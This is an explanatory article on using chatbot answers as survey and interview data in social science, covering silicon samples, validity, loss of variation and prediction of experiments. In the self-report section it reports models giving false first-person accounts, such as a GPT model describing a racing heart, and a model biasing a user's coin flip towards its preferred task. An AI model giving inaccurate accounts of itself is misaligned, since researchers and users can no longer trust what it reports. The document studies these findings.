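# Using language model outputs as interview data in social science research

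## What it means to use a language model's answers as interview data

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chatbot is a language model that people can talk to. Social scientists give language models survey questions, experimental tasks and interview guides, then analyse the replies much as they would analyse people's. Some want a cheap and fast substitute for human respondents. Others want to find out what a model has learned about a group or subject, or what the model itself is like. AI developers also question their own models for this last reason when they assess them.

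Researchers usually know whose answer they have when they interview a person. A nurse's account of her hospital is her own, even if it is inaccurate. The same account from a chatbot could be a guess about nurses, a summary of what people have written about nurses, or a clue to how the model behaves. Researchers have to decide which of these they are studying before they ask whether the answer is any good. Knowing how a model produces answers helps with that decision.

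### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the loop that produces text from these probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred draws.

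Because the model draws its answers at random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. At T = 1, about 80 runs in 100 produce "yes". At T = 0.5 about 94 do, at T = 2 about 67 do, and as T approaches zero the number approaches 100. An 80–20 split across runs, unlike a poll result, therefore depends partly on the temperature setting.

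Researchers cannot always change a model's temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), several of its newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. Anthropic also retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, so researchers now have to apply for special research access to repeat a study on those models.

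The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversation. This produces a base model, which will continue any document in any voice. Post-training then gives the model the character that users meet. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's lines are more often helpful, accurate and harmless. The character depends heavily on the dialogue format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and produced the rest of the file instead of a poem.

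A system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. It can describe a situation, set rules or assign a role. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat interviews from their own past projects with a model, and gave them a prompt template. The template contained the study's topic, the line "Imagine you are [participant description]", and instructions to include lived experiences and anecdotes and to avoid bullet points. An instruction that tells the model whom to answer as is called a persona prompt.

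A model given a persona prompt may still answer as its default Assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes internally while producing an answer. The main dimension along which the roles differed ran from bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default Assistant almost at the consultants' extreme. Given roles near that end, such as lawyer or researcher, models typically took on the job but still described themselves as language models. A researcher trying to interview a simulated lawyer may therefore get an AI offering legal help. Lu and colleagues also found that models drifted away from the Assistant when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, so an interview made up of such questions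 may change the persona that answers them.

### Three uses of an answer

A simulated participant is a model that a researcher asks to answer as a person, or a kind of person, would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which the researcher gives the model some background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, and an experimental condition, then asks how this type of person would respond. A set of simulated participants whose characteristics match those of a human sample is called a silicon sample. Researchers treat the answers as evidence about a human population, so the model's own characteristics matter only to the extent that they distort that evidence.

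An informant is a chatbot that a researcher interviews in its own assistant voice about a group, a culture or a subject. Its answers are primarily evidence about the text on which developers trained the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that models are cultural technologies like the printing press, which pass on content without creating any. One objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that even new text may inherit its meaning from the human text behind it, but they argue that novel reference, where a model's words seem to pick out something new, is a separate problem for the idea. If the library comparison is roughly right, interviewing an informant is a way of consulting an archive, though the researcher usually doesn't know what the archive contains,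 and the developer has further trained the model in how to answer.

A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own traits, values, states or likely behaviour. Researchers who collect self-reports treat them as evidence about the model. Some self-reports cannot be true. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) cite a case in which researchers asked a GPT model to talk about something that made it anxious, and it described public speaking, a racing heart and sweating palms. Marks and colleagues give a milder case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Both models produced what a person would plausibly have said. Other self-reports may still be true, but fluent first-person prose is not enough to show that they are.

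A researcher can show that a language model's answer to a question like "Do you trust your employer?" is wrong by checking it against a criterion. A criterion is an independent measurement, such as human answers or observed behaviour. Each use of the model's answers needs a different criterion.

A model instructed to answer an interview question as a hospital nurse might reply, "Mostly, though less since the staffing cuts." That reply on its own cannot be wrong, because the nurse does not exist. If the researcher runs the question a thousand times, varying the nurse's age, post and region, and 70 percent of the replies are favourable, that figure is a claim about nurses. A survey of real nurses from the same population, with the same wording, could refute it by finding 45 percent. Running the question more times would not support the claim, because it would only measure more precisely how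 one model responds to one set of prompts.

Next, the researcher asks the chatbot whether nurses trust their employers, and it replies in its ordinary voice that they tend to trust ward managers and distrust executives. The researcher could check this answer against the written record, by coding a sample of articles, union statements and forum threads to see whether the summary is fair, or, again, against a survey of nurses. The answer could match the written record but not the survey, for instance if the nurses who write about their employers are angrier than those who don't. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about nurses therefore needs the survey.

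The third version asks the chatbot about itself. Because a chatbot has no employer in the usual sense, the question becomes "Do you trust the company that developed you?" If the model answers yes, neither surveys of humans nor the written record can test that answer, so it has to be compared with what the model does. A researcher could give the model pairs of tasks that are identical except that a factual claim comes from its developer in one and from another company in the other, and count how often it checks the claim before relying on it. If it checks the developer's claims just as often as the other company's, the professed trust makes no difference to this behaviour, and the answer fails as a description of it. The developer also did the post-training and could have trained in a stock reply, so the answer may be good evidence of what the developer wanted the model to say and no evidence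 of anything else.

### Validity, reliability and correlation

Validity is the degree to which an answer measures what the researcher says it measures. It depends on the claim the answer is used to support, so the informant's reply about ward managers could be valid as a summary of published writing but not as a description of nurses. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, whether or not the result is right.

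A model's answer can be highly reliable as a measure and still be wrong, as an example from Shanahan and colleagues shows. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022, and it has no access to the internet or the date, it will answer that the world champions are France, who won in 2018. Asked a hundred times, it will most likely give the same answer every time. Consistency is still useful, according to Shanahan and colleagues, because an answer that a model is making up tends to change when the user regenerates it, whereas a falsehood that training has fixed in the model's parameters comes out much the same each time. Repeating a question can therefore help to identify made-up answers, but it cannot show whether a consistent answer is true.

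Another problem with models is that their reliability depends partly on settings. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero gets nearly identical answers on every run but learns nothing new about whether they are right. With people, researchers usually measure reliability by asking the same questions again later, and it limits how well anything could predict their answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that took this limit into account. Researchers built simulations of 1,000 people from long interviews, and asked the people the same survey questions again after two weeks. The simulations reproduced the original answers 85 percent as accurately as the people did. If people repeated 80 percent of their own answers, for example, a score of 85 percent would mean that the simulations matched 68 percent of the original answers.

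Researchers often compare models with people using a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. A model's predictions can correlate highly with the actual effects and still be the wrong size. If three experiments shift people's opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts shifts of 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is twice the actual shift. Hullman and colleagues report a correlation of roughly 0.85 between predicted and actual effects across 70 survey experiments, with the model overestimating the effects. Such predictions may be good enough for choosing which of several messages to test on people first, but not for estimating how much a message will change their minds.

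Hullman and colleagues note that there is little consensus on what it takes to show that simulated participants are valid. Some researchers check whether effects point in the right direction, others compare whole distributions of answers, and others ask human judges whether they can tell model text from human text. The last test seems the weakest to me, because a reply can sound like something a nurse would say and still misstate what most nurses think.

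### Who is answering

A self-report can be valid only if there is something for it to describe, and researchers disagree about whether a language model's self-reports meet this condition. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a dialogue model is best understood as playing a role. Given a description of a character and the start of a conversation, it produces what such a character would plausibly say next, drawing on the novels, interviews and forum arguments in its training text. They argue that the model does not settle on one character in advance, and compare it to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks a model playing this game to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. On this account, it is "role-play all the way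 down", with no authentic voice underneath.

If so, the nurse and the Assistant are both parts the model plays, and a self-report is what it produces when the part is an AI. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that their account is limited to base models and that the effect of later fine-tuning on it is unclear. They also point out that a model could easily pass the twenty-questions test by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. They made that point in passing in 2023, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a reasoning step that users cannot switch off.

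The rival reading is that a trained model has stable dispositions of its own, which its answers may or may not report correctly. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users are dealing with a quasi-agent that has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, these are states that explain behaviour as beliefs and desires do, even if they lack other features of beliefs and desires. Berger and Dung set out a related argument from persistence. If a model never drops a character, and always does what someone with the character's beliefs and desires would do, then calling its behaviour role-play adds no predictions, and it makes more sense to say that the model has realised the character. They leave open how persistent the character must be.

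A LessWrong forum post, *role playing vs self modelling*, gives another reason to think that the Assistant is a special case. When a model plays John F. Kennedy, the role soon conflicts with the model's actual situation, because Kennedy did not speak every major language or work with a Python interpreter. The role of an AI assistant fits better, since the users, files and tools are really there. Training that involves acting and getting results should therefore push the Assistant towards being an accurate description of the model itself, which it would never do for Kennedy or the nurse. This seems right for matters on which the model gets feedback, such as which tasks it can do, but it is much less clear for trust or anxiety.

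Marks and colleagues take an intermediate position, in which post-training refines one of the many characters that the base model can simulate. One of their experiments is evidence against the idea that preferences appear only in what the character says. They wrote a user message proposing a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the model would calculate a dice probability, and if it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, it kept favouring the outcome that led to the task it prefers as the Assistant, while its base model typically stayed near 50–50. Marks and colleagues do not think such results settle how much of a model's behaviour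 the character explains.

Researchers disagree about what entity would have these dispositions. Chalmers ties the quasi-agent to a single thread of conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further and argue that the character emerges between the user and the model as each tries to anticipate the other. They argue that this character is a real entity with beliefs and desires, not merely something users project onto the text, but they stay neutral on whether it is conscious. If they are right, an interviewer's questions help create the respondent, and a self-report from one conversation may not hold for the next.

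Interviews alone are very unlikely to show which reading is correct. Berger and Dung point out that a good enough role-player gives the same answers as the agent it plays, and that "role-play" is loose enough that its defenders can often fit it to whatever the model does. It is easier to test whether a model's answers about itself stay the same across conversations and match what it does elsewhere. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour.

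## Simulated survey respondents compared with real ones

Simulated participants are easier to check than informants or self-reports, because researchers can often compare their answers with a survey that real people have already taken. Researchers have done this many times since 2022. The simulated answers often come close to a population's overall percentages on well-known political questions. They are much less accurate about how opinions relate to one another and what any one person thinks.

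### How to build and score a silicon sample

A researcher starts with the data file from a human survey, which has one row per respondent and one column per question. A program turns some of the columns, such as age, region and party, into a short description of each respondent, often in the first person ("I am female. I am 54 years old"). It then sends the model the description, one of the remaining questions and the answer options, and records the option the model picks. The program repeats this for every respondent and question, which gives the researcher a second file with the same rows and columns, and any analysis can be run on both. Simulating a survey of 2,000 people and 50 questions takes 100,000 requests if the program sends one question at a time.

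The simplest analysis compares the percentage of each sample that chose each option. If 40 percent of people and 52 percent of simulated participants choose "agree", the error is 12 percentage points. A more demanding analysis compares subgroups and relations between variables, such as whether people who distrust parliament also distrust the police. The hardest test checks whether the model's answer for each person matches the answer that person gave.

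A simulated sample can pass the simplest test and fail the others. Suppose a town asks four renters and four homeowners whether they favour a new bus lane and a higher parking fee, and a model then answers the same questions for each of them.

| | Residents | Simulated residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favour the bus lane | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Favour the parking fee | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Renters who favour the bus lane | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
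| Homeowners who favour the bus lane | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Bus lane supporters who also favour the fee | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Bus lane answers that match the real person's | – | 4 of 8 |

The model gets both overall percentages exactly right. But the simulated town has no divide between renters and homeowners, and support for the bus lane doesn't predict support for the fee, although in the real town the same people want both. The model's predictions for individuals are no more accurate than a coin toss would be on average. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study of opinion in Singapore, makes the same point about whole surveys: a silicon sample could get every average right and still combine them into a pattern of opinion that no human population has.

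Pooling survey questions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared two small open models with the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.82 for the better model when all 42 questions were pooled. When the correlation was calculated separately for each question, the median was 0.44. The pooled figure also reflects the model giving larger numbers on a 0–10 scale than on a 1–4 scale, which has nothing to do with differences between countries.

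### Results on early models

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon samples, and coined the term, in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If V is a vote and B is a person's background, the overall vote is the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) across all backgrounds. GPT-3 would get P(B), the mix of backgrounds, wrong because it was trained on internet text, whose writers are not representative of any electorate. They proposed taking the backgrounds from a representative survey instead. This corrects the mix, but it helps only if P(V | B), the model's estimate of how each kind of person votes, is accurate.

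Argyle and colleagues called this kind of accuracy algorithmic fidelity, which they defined as the degree to which relations between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups. They set four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from people's, and should be able to infer the respondent's background from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the description given to the model, and the patterns linking attitudes, backgrounds and behaviour should match those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for these criteria.

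In its best-known test, "Out of One, Many" (Argyle et al., 2023) compared GPT-3's answers with those of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 was 39.1 percent in GPT-3's answers and 40.4 percent among the human respondents. Donald Trump's share was 43.2 percent in GPT-3's answers and 47.7 percent among the respondents in 2016, and 47.2 and 41.2 percent in 2020. GPT-3's answer matched the individual respondent's reported vote in 85 to 89 percent of cases.

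That level of agreement is impressive for a model of its time, but the descriptions included the respondent's party and ideology, which make most American votes easy to guess. Agreement was 97 percent for strong partisans. For independents with no party leaning, it was 59 percent in 2012, 62 percent in 2016 and 53 percent in 2020, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

In another test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 eleven of a respondent's survey answers and asked for the twelfth. They measured how strongly pairs of answers were related using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. On average, Cramér's V was 0.026 lower for GPT-3's answers than for the human ones. They did not compare these answers person by person, and wrote that they did not expect an exact match at that level.

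Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option, rather than sampling answers, and compared this distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. Their score for one question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of options and W is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" and a model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", the next of four options, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the model puts it all on "not at all", the last option, the score is 0.

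When prompts didn't describe a respondent, the answers of all 60 groups were closer to the general public's than any model's were. The gap between most models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Telling a model which group to answer as usually helped a little, but it removed none of the differences in how well the model represented different groups. Post-training seemed to make the answers too uniform. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, so a thousand answers sampled from it for the same question would have been nearly unanimous.

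Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT 3.5 could reproduce how warmly people feel towards groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants. Its overall averages looked reasonable, but 48 percent of the regression coefficients calculated from its answers differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. These coefficients estimate how much an answer changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay the same, so a researcher could have concluded that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel cooler. The same prompt also gave noticeably milder answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

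These models are all several generations old, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how a current model would perform. But newer models have made the same kinds of error, including giving answers that vary too little.

### Loss of variation

Simulated respondents of the same age, sex and party usually disagree with one another less than real ones do. Researchers measure this by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the human ones. If five people answer 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale and their simulated counterparts answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, both averages are 5 but the ratio is 0.5. In Wang's European comparison, the ratio was about 0.6.

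Researchers who use simulated answers to plan a study will recruit too few people if those answers vary too little. The number of people needed to detect a difference of a given size grows with the square of the standard deviation, so if the simulated standard deviation is half the real one, a researcher would recruit a quarter of the people required. In the tests by Bisbee and colleagues, the chatbot's answers also exaggerated the difference under study, and the two errors together led to an estimated sample size roughly a tenth of the correct one.

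Other prediction methods can also produce answers that vary less than people's. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three open language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that learns from examples, on a survey of Taiwanese voters. The average ratio of simulated to real variation was 0.72 for the random forest and between 0.67 and 0.85 for the language models. Some loss of variation is expected even from a good method, because predictions about individuals based on limited information should stay close to the average. The language models' ratios differed widely between questions. They were between 0.32 and 0.46 on whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good, but on independence from China, two of the models varied more than people did. Ku and colleagues had also included the population's actual distribution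 of answers in the prompt, which probably helped the models match the real variation.

A model that makes the best guess for each person will produce less varied answers than real people give. Wang calculated that five demographic characteristics predict Europeans' answers with a correlation of about 0.21, so best guesses based on them would have only about 21 percent of the human variation. The rest comes from things the description leaves out, such as a person's friends, work and past. A model can make up the shortfall with random draws, and this seems to be mostly what happened in Wang's simulation. When Wang ran it again, 95 percent of the variation within countries was random differences between runs. Raising the temperature would bring the ratio of simulated to human variation closer to 1 without making any simulated person more like the real one.

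### Percentages outside familiar politics

*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) is one of the broadest recent tests of whether simulated respondents reproduce overall percentages. Verasight, which ran the test, sells human survey data and so has a commercial interest in simulated samples doing badly, though it describes its method in detail. Morris and Leff put questions from other pollsters and market researchers to 2,000 American adults and had GPT-5.2 answer for the same people. Across 52 questions with a single answer, the average error was 14.5 percentage points, which can easily make a minority look like a majority.

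The error depended heavily on the topic, averaging 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. It was only 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, but 33 on whether employers respect online degrees. Morris and Leff explain that the model does well when the media discuss a subject often and when party predicts people's views, and the descriptions included each person's 2024 vote. An earlier Verasight test found errors of about four points on common political questions for the whole population but about ten points for subgroups, so errors in different groups had partly cancelled out.

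Morris and Leff excluded questions that allow several answers from these averages because the model did so badly on them. The model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including four that more than 30 percent of people had chosen.

Elections test simulated respondents against a result that nobody knows in advance and that doesn't depend on the quality of another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that simulated samples missed the margin between the two main parties in 14 Senate races by an average of 8.3 points, with large misses given extra weight. Polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4 points. The simulation did respectably, but it was still less accurate than the polls, even on the subject where simulation works best.

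The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that runs human surveys, tested digital twins, which are simulated participants built from real people's earlier answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion piece, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

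In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) found that five AI models gave survey answers that resembled one another more than they resembled those of real people. The researchers surveyed 420 software developers and designers in Silicon Valley about ethics and politics at work, then had each model complete the questionnaire 420 times. They believed nobody had asked these questions before, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The simulated respondents had plausible ages, backgrounds and party loyalties, but only roughly 30 percent said they would build a feature that restricts freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with 74 percent of the real ones. Because the models made similar errors, averaging their answers would do little to cancel those errors.

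This agreement probably arises because companies train their models on similar text, including a good deal of public writing about technology workers who refuse unethical orders. A researcher without the human data might have mistaken it for five independent confirmations.

The models in this study generated respondents in batches from a general description of the workforce. A true silicon sample would match each respondent to a real person, so this is a looser test. Miklian and colleagues dropped DeepSeek from the later analysis because it repeated answers word for word. They also contradict themselves on whether the models underestimated how many developers think their chief executive's values shape products. The gap on compliance is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but reading much into smaller gaps would be risky.

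### Relations between answers, and individual people

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 simulate 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey that asked which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The models answered for each person repeatedly, 554,940 times in all. Real respondents liked 24 percent of the genres on average, and the models' averages were 16 to 22 percentage points higher. About 19 percent of real respondents said they liked folk music, compared with 82 percent of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

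Ma and colleagues then calculated Cramér's V for all 136 pairs of genres. The average was similar in the simulated data (0.25) and the human data (0.26), but the values for individual pairs had a correlation of only 0.06 between the two datasets. The association between liking blues and liking classic rock was 0.40 in the human data and 0.04 in the simulated data. The association between hip-hop and bluegrass, which hardly exists among real listeners (0.07), was 0.61 in the simulated data. Cramér's V has no sign, so it does not show whether simulated bluegrass fans were more or less likely to like hip-hop. In many genres, the models also tied taste too closely to age, income, gender and race, which is part of the wider problem of stereotyped group answers.

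An average difference near zero, like the one Argyle and colleagues reported, can hide errors that cancel out. They also plotted the individual pairs and found most of them close, but their data concerned politics rather than taste. Ma and colleagues suggest that this difference in subject may explain why the results differ. People argue about politics in writing but mostly just listen to music, so a model may learn from text that opera is for the rich without learning who actually listens to it. The study by Ma and colleagues cannot test this explanation, but Verasight's results by topic are consistent with it.

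Within a country, Wang found a median correlation of at most 0.028 between a simulated person's answers and the real person's. Simple regression achieved 0.21 with five characteristics, while the models were given up to 20 and made little use of them. When Wang gave the better model only age, gender and birth year, its median correlation with real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding further details brought no consistent improvement. The model was in effect answering as a typical Swede or Bulgarian would. A good match on a country's averages also did not guarantee a good match on its individuals. Switzerland was among the best countries for averages but did much worse than Israel for individuals.

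Both of Wang's models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and had only demographic information and political leanings. In the Taiwanese test, Ku and colleagues used larger models, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and gave them 28 of each person's actual answers to predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. The best model, Qwen3.5, was right 52.1 percent of the time. It worked zero-shot, meaning without examples of other respondents' answers.

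The model's 52 percent accuracy was higher than the 46.6 percent it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer, but lower than the 58.3 percent scored by a random forest trained on about 960 other respondents. The prompt had already told the model how common each answer was, so its gain over guessing came from people's other answers. That gain was about half the random forest's. The model did best on which party would most improve welfare, where the three models averaged 67 percent. On independence or unification with China, which used an 11-point scale, they scored 23 percent and the random forest 56. Ku and colleagues had no figures on how often people would repeat their own answers, so it is unknown how close any of these scores is to the highest achievable.

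### Whether averages are enough for a pilot

Many defenders of silicon samples can accept most of these results because they do not propose to replace human surveys. Argyle and colleagues suggest using simulated participants to try out question wordings, choose between measures and find relations worth studying before spending money on people. Their simulation of how voters describe the two parties cost $29. Anthis and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that simulations could complement human data, which are expensive and miss the people who don't respond. Several critics also accept simulation for piloting. Ku and colleagues consider it good enough for that but not for replacing a survey, and Morris and Leff accept it for well-established political topics when subgroups are not critical.

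The best evidence for this position comes from comparing options, where only the order has to be right. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs that covered 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated consumers reached about 90 percent of human survey reliability. The study measured what people said they would buy rather than what they bought, but a human pilot would have had the same limitation. Wang's model also ranked countries moderately well. A simple average of neighbouring countries ranked them about as well and estimated their levels far more accurately, though that method requires existing answers to the same question from those neighbours.

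The errors described above affect any pilot that has to do more than rank options. Simulated answers vary less than real ones, so they can't safely be used to decide how many people to recruit. The music results suggest that, outside politics, a researcher looking for relationships worth studying could spend the whole budget on patterns that exist only in the model's answers. Even the averages can be far off on unfamiliar subjects, which new surveys often cover.

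Miklian and colleagues propose a more modest use that takes advantage of this weakness. Because the models gave the conventional view of Silicon Valley, their answers can serve as a record of what people expect before the survey begins. The researchers had expected most developers to refuse unethical orders, and writing that down beforehand would have made it obvious which human answers were surprising.

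Researchers also use pilots to find questions that respondents misunderstand, but a model can misread questions that people understand. Wang's model ranked countries backwards on 10 of the 13 questions whose number scale ran in the opposite direction to the question. Labeling the ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. The human respondents had heard the full question and seen a card with labels, so researchers piloting the questions on the model would have found a problem that those respondents did not have.

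## Simulated participants in experiments and digital twins of real people

Experimenters, unlike pollsters, want to know how much something changes what people think or do. In a typical survey experiment, a researcher randomly divides participants into two groups. The treatment group might read an article about vaccine safety while the control group reads nothing. The treatment effect is the treatment group's average answer minus the control group's. To simulate the experiment, the researcher writes persona prompts as for a silicon sample, adds the article to half of them, and calculates the same difference from the model's answers.

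A model that predicts opinions badly can still predict a treatment's effect correctly, because an error that is the same in the treatment and control groups cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other. Suppose 40 percent of real people in the control group and 45 percent in the treatment group would accept a vaccine, and the model predicts 55 and 60 percent. Both predictions are 15 points too high, but the predicted effect of 5 points is right. A model that predicts 40 and 52 percent would be right about the control group but would put the effect at 12 points instead of 5. A model's accuracy on surveys therefore isn't enough to judge its accuracy on experiments.

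Exaggerated effects are not surprising. A person may skim the article or may have heard its arguments before, whereas a model that has only a few demographic facts and the article may give the article too much weight.

### Memorised results and new ones

One of the largest tests is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024). They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave out treatments that failed. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in each condition. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters, although it overestimated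 the size of the effects.

A high correlation could also come from memorisation, in which a model reproduces a published result from its training text. GPT-4's training text included a great deal of academic writing. If an article in that text reported that a message raised support for a carbon tax, the model's "prediction" of the same effect might only be recall, which would not show how well it can predict the results of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

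Hewitt and colleagues tested for memorisation by separately analysing studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. If memorisation explained the accuracy, the correlation should have dropped for these studies, but it was 0.90. GPT-4 may still have drawn on similar earlier experiments, but human experts do that too, and it counts as prediction. Economists have since formalised the requirement that test results be absent from the training data.

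The same check is harder to run on newer models. In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Hewitt explains that their training data include more recent studies and that some models can search the web. Researchers may need to build an archive of studies that have never been online. Until they do, the clearest evidence against memorisation comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Current models may well predict experiments better than GPT-4 did, but a high score on published studies would not be enough to show this, because the models may have already seen the results.

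Anthis and colleagues point out that GPT-4's predictions correlated poorly with the results of field experiments, which measure behaviour in everyday settings, and with differences in how demographic groups respond to a treatment. A campaign could reasonably use such a model to shortlist messages for the whole public, but not to choose a message for a specific group, such as older women.

Results for one model may not hold for the next. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had two models forecast a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The combined forecasts of 119 human experts had a correlation of 0.87.

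### High replication rates and false positives

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues (2025) that used language models to simulate 156 randomly selected experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in the human samples.

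Simple counts show how both figures can be true. Suppose a researcher simulates 200 experiments, half of which found an effect in humans, and the model performs at these two rates. (The rates may come from different models, so this is an illustration.)

| | Effect in humans | No effect in humans | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model finds an effect | 81 | 83 | 164 |
| Model finds no effect | 19 | 17 | 36 |
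| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

When the simulation shows an effect, the human experiment also found one in 81 of 164 cases, or 49 percent. The researcher already knew that half of the human experiments had found an effect, so the simulation added no information. When the simulation shows no effect, 19 of the 36 human experiments had found an effect.

A model's replication rate is informative only alongside its false positive rate. Testing the model on published experiments can hide a high false positive rate, because journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect. If 900 of 1,000 published experiments had found an effect, the same model would find 729 of those effects and 83 false ones. It would be right about 90 percent of the time when it reported an effect, as would anyone who answered "effect" to every question.

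Some of these false positives may be real effects that the human experiments were too small to detect. That can hardly explain most of them, because the simulations produced effects slightly more often where the human experiments had shown none than where they had shown one.

Simulated participants often exaggerate effects and vary too little in their answers, and together these errors can make an effect significant in a simulation when it would not be in a human sample. Researchers test significance by dividing the difference between two groups by its standard error, which is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/n) when each group has n people. A result above about 1.96 is significant. Suppose a message moves people 2 points on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation is 20 and each group has 100 people. The standard error is 2.83 and the result is 0.71, which is far from significant.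 If the simulation doubles the effect and halves the standard deviation, the result quadruples to 2.83, which is significant. Researchers can also add simulated participants at almost no cost, which shrinks the standard error until nearly any difference is significant.

In the study by Cui and colleagues, the simulated effect sizes correlated with the human ones at about 0.5, well below the figure from Hewitt and colleagues. *The AI interviewer* gives results from an earlier version of the study, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of main effects but only 47 percent of interactions, where the size of an effect depends on another factor. Simulations seem better at showing that a treatment works than when or for whom it works.

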